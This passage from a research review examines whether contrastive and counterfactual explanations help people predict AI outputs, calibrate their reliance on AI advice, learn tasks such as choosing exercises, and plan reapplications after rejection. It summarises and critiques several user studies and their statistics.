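| Gradient, contrastive | 65.6 | 79.0 | 52.3 | 63.9 |
| Erasure, ordinary | 63.1 | 79.0 | 47.3 | 46.5 |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6 | 77.0 | 52.3 | 64.9 |

Each contrastive explanation was compared with an ordinary one that used the same method and format, so the baseline isolated the effect of contrast very well. But the contrastive explanations led to only about 13 more correct predictions out of 800 for gradients and 12 for erasure. Yin and Neubig report that both differences are significant in a statistical model that accounts for differences between students and between word pairs. Without that adjustment, the margin of error for each difference is nearly 5 percentage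 points, and with only ten students it is hard to know whether the result would hold for other people.

Contrastive explanations seemed to help more when the model was wrong, but students' accuracy was still close to the 50% expected from guessing. Students found contrastive erasure useful 65% of the time and ordinary erasure 47% of the time, but their overall accuracy with the two methods differed by only 1.5 points.

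The experiment also supplied the foil. Every student saw the two candidate words, so the contrastive explanation always answered their question. Outside an experiment, the system would usually have to pick the foil from thousands of alternatives.

### Newer models

These are early results, and the methods have since improved. The X-ray classifier was a version of AlexNet, a design from 2012, and the text experiment used GPT-2. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) compares GANterfactual with newer image techniques, including a diffusion model. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) extends contrastive attribution to speech translation, where it can show which parts of a recording led a model to use the feminine form of an Italian adjective rather than the masculine.

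It is hard to find experiments from 2025 or 2026 that give people contrastive or counterfactual explanations of a language model and test whether they can predict its output. For images, *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) showed interactive counterfactuals to 24 people, but the study was exploratory and used mock-up explanations.

The closest recent study of a language model tested the model's explanations of its own answers. These explanations were not designed to be contrastive. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer altered questions. For example, a participant might learn how it answered "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" and then predict its answer about a sports car. Explanations raised accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

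Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models. With explanations, the stronger model's accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points on average and the weaker model's by about 30. The comparison with people is inexact because these averages cover explanations from three models, whereas people saw only GPT-4's. Still, it suggests that language models are poor substitutes for people in such tests. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that researchers often use them anyway because human studies are hard to scale, and warns that these simulators can bypass the explanation.

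Language models can also write counterfactual explanations that are false. When an algorithm finds that a debt ratio of 30 would have secured the loan, it has run the lender's model to check, but a language model can describe what would have changed its answer without checking. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to explain their behaviour and tested the explanations on five other language models, which had to predict the first model's response to altered prompts. The explanations helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones worse, because the confident, specific counterfactuals in them were often wrong.

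Researchers can check a contrastive explanation in a similar way. If a model says it rejected a job candidate for lacking some qualification, they can add the qualification to the candidate's profile and ask again. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) does this with several language models and compares the effect with that of adding an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. A user study could run this check first and show people only the explanations that pass, so that false explanations would not account for a null result.

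## Do they help people decide when to follow an AI's advice?

Counterfactual explanations may help people notice wrong advice, but the evidence is limited. One encouraging result comes from an unplanned analysis of loan decisions and is based on only three applications. Judges disregarded the counterfactuals that researchers showed them. Explanations that give arguments both for and against an answer have tended to reduce over-reliance, though it is often unclear whether the arguments caused the reduction.

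### Two ways an explanation could change reliance

Suppose one of the lender's loan officers makes each decision herself after seeing the model's recommendation. The model recommends turning an applicant down, and the explanation says it would have recommended approval if his debt ratio were 30 instead of 40. The officer knows that he has just paid off his car, so the figure of 40 is out of date. She can see from the explanation that the recommendation rests on a mistake, and she overrides it. If the figure had been right, she would not have had this reason to object. On this account, explanations help people decide when to follow a model's advice by exposing bad reasons behind it.

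The same explanation could also simply persuade the officer. Because it sounds precise and well considered, she may accept the recommendation without checking the figure. She would then follow more of the model's advice, whether it is good or bad. An explanation that lists reasons for doubt could instead make her reject more of the advice, good or bad.

| Effect of the explanation | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
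|---|---|---|
| Exposes bad reasons | Falls | Stays the same or falls |
| Persuades | Rises | Falls |
| Creates general doubt | Falls | Rises |

Accuracy alone can't distinguish people who have become better at telling good advice from bad from people who simply follow more of it. If an AI is right 70% of the time on a task with two possible answers, and people follow both its correct and its wrong advice 10 percentage points more often, their accuracy rises by 4 points though their judgement is no better. A better measure is the share of correct advice they follow minus the share of wrong advice they follow, because this difference grows only if their judgement improves.

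### Ordinary explanations and agreement

Most evidence for the persuasion account comes from explanations without a foil. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people recruited online to judge either whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student had passed a class. One group saw only a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Three other groups also read a short explanation of the prediction, written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Participants learned the correct answer after each of their 20 decisions.

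People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03), but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). The accuracy result doesn't by itself show that the explanations failed to help people tell correct predictions from wrong ones. If people had followed all advice 5 percentage points more often, accuracy would have risen by only about 2 points, which the experiment could easily have missed. An exploratory analysis by Marusich and colleagues is more informative because it separated correct predictions from wrong ones. Much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions, as the persuasion account predicts.

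A few plausible reasons in plain language seem to have been enough to raise agreement. The neutral explanations raised it more than the extremely persuasive ones did, and people took longer to decide after reading the persuasive ones.

### Counterfactuals and crowd workers

A counterfactual might do better, since it names a specific fact that the decision depended on and the reader may be able to check it. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested this alongside several other styles. They recruited 288 people online, most with little experience of lending, and randomly assigned them to six groups of about 48. One group decided on loans with no AI. Another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy. The other four saw the same information with an explanation:

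- **Counterfactuals** showed three altered applications that would have received the other decision.
- **Feature attributions** were SHAP scores for each feature.
- **Examples** were the three most similar applications in the training data, with the AI's decision on each.
- **Rules** gave conditions under which the AI nearly always made the same decision.

Participants practised on eight applications with feedback, then decided on eight more without feedback. The AI was right on five of the second eight, although the screen showed its accuracy as 83%.

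The researchers had predicted that feature attributions would lead to the most accurate decisions, partly because of an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin on predicting whether defendants would reoffend. According to Cau and Spano's summary, that experiment tested whether counterfactuals, nearest neighbours and two kinds of feature-based explanation helped people understand the model, recognise its uncertainty and trust it appropriately. When people knew something about the subject, scores for each feature's contribution met more of these three criteria than the alternatives.

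The results did not support the prediction. Feature attributions raised the odds of a correct decision by a factor of about 1.4 (p = 0.035) and counterfactuals by about 1.5 (p = 0.015), but neither result met the 0.01 threshold the researchers had set to account for running several tests. The two estimates are also too close to justify preferring either style.

An unplanned analysis took account of whether the advice was correct. In the statistical model for accuracy, counterfactuals had a coefficient of 0.87 (p = 0.0015), and their interaction with correct advice had a coefficient of −0.84 (p = 0.013). If wrong advice was the reference category, as the labels suggest, counterfactuals raised the odds of a correct decision by a factor of about 2.4 when the advice was wrong. When it was right, they had almost no effect, because the two coefficients nearly cancel. We would expect this pattern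 if counterfactuals expose bad reasons.

When the AI was already right, the coefficients add up to about zero, which implies that counterfactuals had no benefit but gives no sign of harm. Cau and Spano instead suggest that counterfactuals improve decisions overall but sometimes confuse people in these cases. Another interaction shows that the effect of counterfactuals on reliance differed between correct and wrong advice. Cau and Spano report that counterfactuals made people rely more on correct advice, but the interaction would look the same if people had instead followed wrong advice less often.

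There are reasons to be cautious about either interpretation. All participants judged the same eight applications, and the AI was wrong on only three, so the counterfactuals for those three may have been unusually revealing by chance. The unplanned analysis also tested many combinations of explanation, outcome and type of advice, which makes a few small p-values likely by chance. Finally, the baseline seems to have been the group with no AI, but isolating the effect of the counterfactuals would require a comparison with people who got the same advice without an explanation.

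If the benefit is real, the participants did not seem to notice it. They rated the counterfactuals significantly harder to understand than the feature attributions (p = 0.015).

In the house-price experiment described earlier, Röber and colleagues found that interval counterfactuals made people more willing to let the AI decide. But the experiment did not vary the AI's accuracy, so it provides little evidence on whether these explanations help people decide when to follow its advice.

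### Judges and a risk score

Crowd workers have little experience to judge an AI's advice by. Experts have more, so they should be better at recognising a bad reason if they use the explanation. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) watched eight sitting judges from two US states work with counterfactuals for the Public Safety Assessment. This tool scores defendants on the risk that they will miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial, using nine factors such as age and previous convictions. The scores lead to a recommendation, from unconditional release to much stricter conditions. All the judges worked in districts that used the tool and had 16 years of experience on average.

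The judges thought aloud as they decided realistic but invented cases. They first made a decision with the tool's recommendation, then saw the counterfactuals and could change their minds. Each counterfactual changed a single factor. One might show that the recommendation would have been less restrictive if the defendant had missed one court date instead of two.

The researchers hoped this would show the judges how sensitive the tool was. A judge might learn that a recommendation depended entirely on one old conviction and look into what it was for. Instead, the judges thought the changes had actually happened. One asked whether the defendant now had only one missed court date. Others were puzzled that the screen listed changes in both directions, since a defendant could not have become both more and less risky.

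Once the judges understood that the changes were hypothetical, they generally ignored them and kept their original decisions. They said their job was to decide about the actual defendant. Yacoby and colleagues gave the last four judges a longer, interactive introduction that included ways to use the counterfactuals. Nearly all of these judges could then explain what a counterfactual was, but they made the same mistakes and still did not use the counterfactuals.

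The researchers think the judges' legal training was responsible. Judges often reason counterfactually about what somebody did in a case, such as when they ask whether a victim would have been injured if the defendant had acted differently. The tool's counterfactuals instead changed the defendant's history to reveal something about the tool, but most of the judges were not trying to learn about the tool.

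One judge came close to using the explanations as the researchers had intended. The judge said that if one small change moved a recommendation by several steps, it would raise doubts about "the underlying math" and questions about why the tool was so sensitive. The first account depends on this kind of reasoning, but the judge was describing a hypothetical situation.

The study had no control group and no correct answers to compare the decisions with, so it can't show whether counterfactuals made the judges' reliance better or worse. The judges had also committed themselves before they saw the counterfactuals, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds. Still, all eight misread the display at first, despite receiving instructions and answering comprehension questions. A judge who mistook a hypothetical conviction for a real one could detain someone because of it.

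### Arguments for and against

Some researchers have tried to reduce over-reliance by having a language model give reasons why an answer may be right and reasons why it may be wrong. They often call this a contrastive explanation, but it differs from the kind that Miller and Lipton describe because it doesn't explain why the model chose that answer rather than another.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested such explanations on 80 crowd workers in five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, that other people had written to be hard to check. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements in three of the groups.

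| What people saw | All claims | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 59 | 61 | 49 |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 73 | 79 | 54 |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 74 | 87 | 35 |

ChatGPT's explanations were as useful as the passages overall and took about one minute per claim to read, instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people agreed with it 65% of the time and did worse than people who had no help. Many said that the explanations looked convincing or that they knew too little about the topic to disagree. No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so we can't tell how much the explanations contributed to these mistakes.

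A fourth group saw one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false, both written by ChatGPT. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The argument against it cited Neptune's 14 known moons, which don't contradict the claim. A careful reader could notice this and conclude that the claim was probably true.

Si and colleagues found that these paired arguments significantly reduced over-reliance. But they had also removed ChatGPT's verdict, so the fourth group had no recommendation to follow and would probably have made fewer of ChatGPT's mistakes even if the arguments had been useless. To separate the two changes, the experiment would have needed a group that saw the verdict and both arguments.

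People shown arguments for both sides were no more accurate than people shown the Wikipedia passages. But with 16 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation (roughly 12 percentage points) or more.

A newer experiment kept the AI's answer on the screen. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high-school graduates judged whether an AI had correctly answered difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each of the five groups had 25 people, who judged four correct and four wrong answers and earned a bonus for each accurate judgement.

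One group saw only the answer. Each other group also saw either an argument that the answer was right, arguments for and against it, the model's reasoning trace (the text it generated before answering), or a summary of that trace. The over-reliance and under-reliance figures below are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

| What people saw with the answer | Over-reliance (%) | Under-reliance (%) | Accuracy (%) |
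|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53 | 39 | 53.8 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 52 | 35 | 56.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 58 | 25 | 58.3 |
| Full reasoning trace | 55 | 24 | 60.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 47 | 32 | 60.4 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against an answer improved people's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, but their own figures don't support this. People who saw these arguments accepted 68% of the correct answers and 47% of the wrong ones, while people who saw the full reasoning trace accepted 76% and 55%. The difference is 21 points in both groups, so they were equally good at telling the answers apart. Those who saw the trace were more willing to accept any answer, whether correct or wrong.

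That could still be a reason to choose two-sided explanations where accepting a wrong answer is especially harmful. The differences are also small for an experiment of this size. Each group made about 200 judgements, so the margin of error for the difference in accuracy between two groups is about 10 points, even ignoring that each person made eight of them. The gap between the best groups and the group that saw only the answer is less than 7 points.

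### Matching the explanation to a person's trust

If explanations mainly make people more or less willing to accept advice, it might help to give supporting reasons to people who are too sceptical and reasons for doubt to people who are too trusting. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) built a system that does this and tested it on members of the public answering school science questions and on doctors diagnosing patients from written descriptions of their symptoms.

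Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers simulated the AI to control its accuracy, which was 71% in most conditions and 64% in one where the AI was overconfident.

Trust strongly affected what doctors did when they disagreed with the AI. They switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

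The system therefore showed a supporting explanation when trust was below 5 and a counter-explanation when it was above 8. The supporting explanation gave a few sentences of reasons for the AI's answer. The counter-explanation gave one or two reasons why that answer might be wrong, without rejecting it completely. The researchers first tested each kind separately against a group that saw no explanations. Each group had either 30 members of the public or 20 doctors.

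| Explanation and when it appeared | Change in reliance at those moments | Improvement in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting, when trust was low | Under-reliance fell by 13–31% | 10–19% |
| Counter-explanation, when trust was high | Over-reliance fell by 10–23% | 8–20% |

The ranges cover three settings: the public with a well-calibrated AI, the public with an overconfident AI, and doctors with a well-calibrated AI. Srinivasan and Thomason also report that the sum of over-reliance and under-reliance fell by up to 38%. This sum stays the same when people accept more or less advice regardless of its quality, so the fall suggests that they also became better at telling good advice from bad.

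These gains came from a system that varied both the content of explanations and their timing. To see what timing contributed, the researchers showed other groups the same kinds of explanation on every problem. At moments of low or high trust, these groups saw the same kind of explanation as the adaptive system's users, but they generally benefited less and sometimes did worse than people who saw no explanations. Constant supporting explanations lowered the doctors' accuracy. When the AI was overconfident, constant counter-explanations made members of the public less accurate at moments of high trust. Content alone therefore can't explain the gains. People may pay more attention to an explanation that appears only occasionally.

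The adaptive system also made participants wait 15 seconds before giving a final answer whenever it showed an explanation. In a separate experiment with science questions, a 10-second pause without any explanation also reduced over-reliance when trust was high, so some of the benefit of counter-explanations could have come from the wait. To measure the effect of the text itself, the researchers would need to compare counter-explanations with equally long pauses at the same moments.

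Looking only at moments of high or low trust also makes the groups harder to compare. The researchers randomly assigned people to groups, but an explanation on one problem can change a person's trust on the next. People who reach a trust rating of 9 after reading several counter-explanations may differ from those who reach it without reading any. In a stronger test, researchers would wait until someone's trust was high and then decide at random whether to show the explanation.

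The adaptive system also helped when the advice came from a real language model, a small Llama model. It reduced over-reliance at moments of high trust from 56% to 42%, and under-reliance at moments of low trust from 65% to 44%. But it depended on people rating their trust after every problem, which they would not normally do. When the researchers tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour instead, their best method's estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with the ratings.

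### When people can check the reasons

An explanation can expose a bad reason only if the reader can recognise it as bad. This may be why Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, got such different results on two kinds of problem.

The first task was a set of visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel in a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle first on their own, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation, either written text or a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation. In a second experiment with 100 people, none of the explanations significantly improved accuracy compared with the AI's answer alone either.

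The other problems were logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for US law schools. Eighty people, in four groups of 20, each answered ten questions with advice from ChatGPT, which was right on six of them.

| What people saw | Correct advice followed (%) | Wrong advice corrected (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| With a probability for each option | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |
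| With an expert's explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| With ChatGPT's explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |

With ChatGPT's explanations, people followed more of the correct advice and corrected more of the wrong advice. Persuasion alone would not produce both effects. These people were more accurate than ChatGPT, which was right 60% of the time by design. One likely reason is that readers can compare a written argument with a written question line by line, so they may find the step where the argument goes wrong. A verbal description of a visual pattern is harder to check this way.

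We can't be sure the type of problem made the difference, because the written explanations also came from different AIs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 for the LSAT questions. The groups were small. Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrected mistakes, so one is probably a misprint, but comparisons between pairs of groups do support the accuracy result (p < 0.001). Even in the best group, people left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

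Neither experiment included a contrastive or counterfactual explanation. The LSAT questions would be good for testing one because each already has a short list of foils. A participant could choose an option first, and the AI could then explain why it preferred its own answer to the participant's. If a control group saw an ordinary explanation of the same length, the comparison would show whether addressing a person's own foil helps them catch the AI's mistakes or only makes them quicker to abandon a correct answer.

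## Do they help people learn a task or reverse a decision?

In one large experiment, people learned to choose exercises slightly better from contrastive explanations than from ordinary ones, although this may have depended on the foil. Players of an online game also did better with counterfactuals than with no explanation. When the goal was to reverse a decision, a counterfactual worked about as well as a short ranked list of things to improve. It worked worse when the person had a constraint the algorithm had no information about.

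### Why learning needs its own test

An AI that improves people's decisions could leave them less able to decide without it. Buçinca and colleagues cite a case in which accountants used an automated system for years, and their loss of skill became apparent only when it was withdrawn. They also cite an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which people who received an AI's recommendations with explanations did not get better at the task, though the explanations contained facts they could have learned from.

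One possible reason is that people skim explanations once they have a recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues suggest another reason, that ordinary explanations do not address what the reader gets wrong. Someone who would have chosen exercise B can read the reasons for exercise A and still not know what is wrong with B.

### Predicting what people would have chosen

The experiment tested a way of guessing the foil without asking for it. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for each of several fictional people. One person was Natalie, a 62-year-old retiree who does little exercise, likes indoor and group activities, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible.

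The method starts with a model of expert judgement, which gives each exercise the score

score = w · g(person, exercise)

where g measures how well the exercise fits the person's fitness, goals and preferences, and w contains the weight given to each. The researchers estimated the weights from 322 comparisons between pairs of exercises by an expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement. The highest-scoring exercise is the fact. For Natalie, it is pilates.

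A second model uses the same formula with different weights, which the researchers estimated from the choices of 20 online workers with no special knowledge. The foil is the exercise that this model ranks highest, excluding the fact. For Natalie, the foil is resistance training.

The program then finds where the two exercises differ by multiplying each part of g by the expert's weight and subtracting the foil's values from the fact's. The numbers in this table are invented to show the calculation.

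| Aspect | Pilates | Resistance training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Muscle building | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Flexibility | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Indoor and group activity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Finally, GPT-4 turns the differences into sentences and adds background knowledge, such as how pilates makes muscles more flexible. Participants read that many people would choose resistance training for Natalie and that it may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for her flexibility. The explanation left out intensity and preferences because the two exercises tie on both.

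### What people learned about exercise

Everyone began by choosing exercises for five people without help. They then chose for 14 more people, in most cases with an AI's suggestion and an explanation, and finally for another five without help. The researchers simulated the AI so that it suggested the right exercise in 10 of the 14 cases. They analysed 628 participants in five groups:

- **Predicted foil.** People saw the AI's suggestion compared with the exercise that the model of lay choices had picked.
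- **Own choice as foil.** People chose an exercise first, then saw the AI's suggestion compared with their choice. If the two matched, they saw a non-contrastive explanation.
- **Random foil.** People saw the suggestion compared with one of the other six exercises, picked at random.
- **Non-contrastive.** People saw all the reasons for the suggestion, with no comparison.
- **No AI.** People made all their choices without help.

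The table shows percentages. The first two columns are adjusted for how well people did on the opening five questions, as is over-reliance.

| Group | Correct on the final test, without AI | Correct while using the AI | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted foil | 47 | 56 | 58 |
| Own choice as foil | 43 | 57 | 59 |
| Random foil | 41 | 54 | 54 |
| Non-contrastive | 39 | 58 | 58 |
| No AI | 32 | 31 | |

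People who saw predicted foils did significantly better on the final test than people who saw non-contrastive explanations (d = 0.35, p = 0.02). They scored 8 percentage points higher, or 0.4 of a question on a five-question test. They had seen only 14 cases, so longer use might produce a larger gain. But they took the test immediately afterward, so the gain may not last.

The final test measured how well people chose exercises. They didn't have to predict the AI's suggestions, so the test didn't measure how well they understood it. Someone who learned from the explanations that pilates improves flexibility would do better on the test without knowing how the AI weighs flexibility against muscle. The expert model determined the correct answers, so people who improved had moved closer to the expert's judgement, which the AI followed only in the 10 cases it got right.

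The gap between the no-AI group and the others is harder to interpret. The researchers excluded people who scored near chance or kept choosing the same exercise, but only from the groups with an AI. The no-AI group may therefore have kept more careless participants. This should matter much less for comparisons among the groups with an AI.

None of the contrastive explanations significantly changed over-reliance compared with the non-contrastive ones. When the AI was wrong, it suggested the exercise that lay people were most likely to choose by mistake, and the predicted foil was their next most likely mistake. Participants were comparing two wrong answers, and the AI's was usually better, which gave them little chance to discover its error. Because the wrong suggestions were also popular choices, some people who "followed" them would have chosen the same exercise anyway.

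Wrong suggestions from the AI still lowered people's accuracy. People who saw them chose the right exercise 14% of the time on average, compared with 29% for people who judged the same cases without AI. Predicted foils improved learning but did not change this effect.

People who used the AI could not tell how much they had learned, since how competent they felt had almost no correlation with their learning (r = 0.01). People who saw predicted foils felt freer to make their own decisions than people who saw non-contrastive explanations, perhaps because they could see two options instead of one.

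### Does it have to be the right foil?

The comparison between predicted and random foils is the most informative for Miller's theory because both groups read about two exercises in each case. The non-contrastive group read about only one, so the contrastive groups may have learned more simply because they had more to learn from. The researchers also gave GPT-4 the aspects that mattered according to the expert model for contrastive explanations, but only the suggested exercise and a general list of what experts consider for non-contrastive ones.

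The random-foil group had both of these advantages and scored 41%, only slightly above the non-contrastive group's 39%. This suggests that extra information was not the main reason predicted foils helped. But the evidence that the right foil matters is suggestive but weak, because the difference between predicted and random foils was not quite significant (d = 0.26, p = 0.09 after correction for multiple tests). Detecting an effect of that size with 80% power would take about 230 people per group, and these groups had about 125 and 146.

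Random foils may also have been unusually good in this task. Most of the seven exercises would help the person somewhat, so even a random one was worth considering. Buçinca and colleagues point out that a random alternative to a medical treatment would often be useless or harmful, and explaining why it is worse would waste a doctor's time.

The group that saw their own choices as foils did not learn significantly more than the non-contrastive group (d = 0.16) and did not differ significantly from the predicted-foil group, even though people's own choices should in theory make the best foils because nobody has to guess them. One possible reason is that this group saw fewer contrasts. People without help choose the right exercise about 30% of the time, so in roughly 3 of the 10 cases where the AI was right, they would have agreed with it and seen a non-contrastive explanation. The predicted-foil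 group saw a comparison with a wrong answer every time.

People may also have disliked being corrected. Those who chose first reported feeling less competent, less free and less connected to the AI than people who saw a predicted foil from the start. Asking people for the foil therefore has a drawback, even though it removes the need to guess it.

It is less clear whether predicting people's choices was worth the effort. A simpler method, which Buçinca and colleagues criticise, uses the AI's second-best option as the foil. When they compared the two methods on new fictional people, both picked the same foil 63% of the time. No group in the experiment saw foils chosen by the simpler method, so we do not know whether it would have taught people just as much.

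The predicted foil was also a rough guess, because it described an average person and the 20 workers whose choices were used to build the model often disagreed with one another. On 50 new cases, the model picked the expert's exercise 60% of the time. When it did, the researchers used its second choice as the foil but still presented it on screen as what many people would choose. They recommend trying a model fitted to each user, which might do better.

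Naming a foil can also draw people towards it. When the AI was right, and the foil therefore wrong, people chose a predicted foil 14% of the time and a random foil 13% of the time. People who saw non-contrastive explanations, which did not name the foil, chose it only 5% of the time. Winikoff's study had a different problem, in which explanations used a foil that people may not have been thinking of and so left out the fact they wanted.

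### Learning to feed aliens

What people already know about a familiar topic such as exercise can affect what they learn. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) avoids this by using an invented task. Players choose which plants to feed a group of aliens, without knowing which are nutritious. The group grows after a good choice and shrinks after a bad one. At regular intervals, some players see their recent choices along with a counterfactual, a different selection of plants that would have worked better.

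Players who saw counterfactuals did better at the game than players who saw no explanation, and they found the system more usable. The game rewards choices that a model scores highly, so learning the task is much the same as learning about the model. This makes the game more like the prediction experiments than the exercise experiment is.

However, the size of a player's group of aliens is an imperfect measure of what the player has learned. A counterfactual gives players a better selection of plants, which they could copy in the next round without working out why it is better. As in the SafeLimit experiment, it also gives them an extra example, in this case of what the aliens like.

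The same researchers used the game to compare two kinds of counterfactual in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022). One kind made the smallest change that would have improved the result. The other had to match an example in the model's training data, a common way to keep counterfactuals plausible. The researchers expected the plausible ones to help more, because players would see realistic examples and get a better sense of the data.

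In a study that recruited 100 people, players learned less from plausible counterfactuals than from the closest ones, though the two groups did not differ in how they rated the experience. The researchers suggest that people find an alternative more believable when it is similar to what they actually did, regardless of the training data.

The hidden rule in the game suggests a simpler reason. The aliens did better with more of plant 2, but only if the player also fed them one or two of plant 4, or at least four of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 made no difference. If a player fed them only three of plant 2, the closest counterfactual might add one of plant 4, which shows what was missing. An example from the training data might instead contain four of plant 5 along with some of plants 1 and 3, and the player would have to work out which of the three changes mattered.

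Plausibility may still matter elsewhere. Any combination of plants was possible in the game, so the constraint had no impossible counterfactuals to prevent. The "plausible" combinations were those the researchers had happened to include in the training data. With real data, the closest counterfactual can be nonsense, like the grade average of −1.6 that Wachter and colleagues found.

Both experiments showed players only selections that would have gone better. A counterfactual can also describe a selection that would have gone worse, such as one that would have made the group shrink. This would show players what to keep doing but would not give them a better selection to copy.

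### Planning a second application

Someone who has been turned down for a job or a loan wants to know what to do before she applies again, and may not care about learning the general rule. A counterfactual seems ideal for this because it describes a successful application, though that application may be impractical for reasons the algorithm has no data about. For example, an applicant told to earn more may be unable to work longer hours because she has to look after her children.

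Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, designed three experiments around this problem. Participants played career counsellors helping students whose internship applications had failed. Each student had between 0 and 5 stars in four skills. The counsellor could recommend up to four courses over three semesters, each adding one star to a skill. The aim was to get the student accepted as soon as possible, because the students were short of money and at risk of losing their homes. Participants earned a bonus for each accepted application, which was larger if the student could reapply sooner.

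A logistic regression decided who was accepted, with weights of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the four skills. Participants did not see these weights. In the first experiment, they saw one of two explanations for each rejection:

- **A counterfactual** showed star ratings that would have got the student the internship.
- **Reason codes** listed the three most important skills to improve, in order. Lenders already use similar lists to explain credit scores.

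Suppose a student needs another 2.4 points. Three courses in the most important skill would be enough (3 × 0.8 = 2.4), and this could be the counterfactual. Two courses in that skill and two in the next most important would also work (2 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.6). A counsellor who sees only the counterfactual cannot know about the second plan. One who sees the ranking might guess it but could not be sure it would work.

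The course timetable, which the algorithm did not take into account, determined which plan was better. In half of the tasks, the student could follow the counterfactual and reapply after two semesters. In the other half, following it took three semesters, but a different plan would have worked in two.

### When the advice does not fit

The researchers expected counterfactuals to help more students get accepted, but to delay them when the timetable conflicted with the advice. The results supported only the second prediction. Among the 100 participants in the first experiment, 78.5% of applications succeeded with counterfactuals and 77.2% with reason codes, not a significant difference (p = 0.57). When the timetable conflicted with the advice, successful students took an average of 2.90 semesters with counterfactuals and 2.47 with reason codes (p < 0.0001).

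Every successful plan took two or three semesters, so these averages mean that about 90% of the successful students took three semesters with counterfactuals, compared with about 47% with reason codes. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly in these tasks either, so there is no sign that reason codes saved time by producing riskier plans.

Participants' comments help explain the difference. Most people who saw a counterfactual followed it closely. People who saw reason codes mentioned time more often, and many skipped the top skill when its courses came too late. The counterfactual seems to have drawn people's attention to getting accepted and away from the other goal.

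Counterfactuals did not lead to more acceptances, which is surprising because following one exactly would always work. The people who failed must therefore have changed the plan or misread it. Some wrote that they had replaced a late course with an earlier one in another skill and hoped this would make up for it. They could not check this from the counterfactual, because it did not show how much one skill was worth compared with another.

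When the timetable suited the advice, counterfactuals were slightly faster than reason codes, at 2.00 semesters against 2.08 (p = 0.0002). They saved 0.08 semesters in these tasks but added 0.43 in the others, so they would save time overall only if fewer than about one in six people had a conflicting constraint. Upadhyay and colleagues plausibly argue that such constraints are common in real life, but the experiment could not measure how common they are.

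### More information about the decision

The other two experiments, with 100 and 102 participants, tested whether more detailed explanations did better than reason codes. One used feature attributions, shown as bars indicating how much each skill mattered, and the other used two counterfactuals side by side. The table shows the results of all three experiments. "Conflict" refers to tasks where following the counterfactuals would take three semesters although a two-semester plan existed. For feature attributions, it refers to the equivalent timetable.

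| Experiment and explanation | Accepted (%) | Semesters, no conflict | Semesters, conflict | Preferred by (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: One counterfactual | 78.5 | 2.00 | 2.90 | 74 |
| 1: Reason codes | 77.2 | 2.08 | 2.47 | 26 |
| 2: Feature attributions | 81.0 | 2.09 | 2.62 | 76 |
| 2: Reason codes | 79.2 | 2.06 | 2.52 | 24 |
| 3: Two counterfactuals | 88.1 | 2.00 | 2.95 | 75 |
| 3: Reason codes | 72.3 | 2.01 | 2.36 | 25 |

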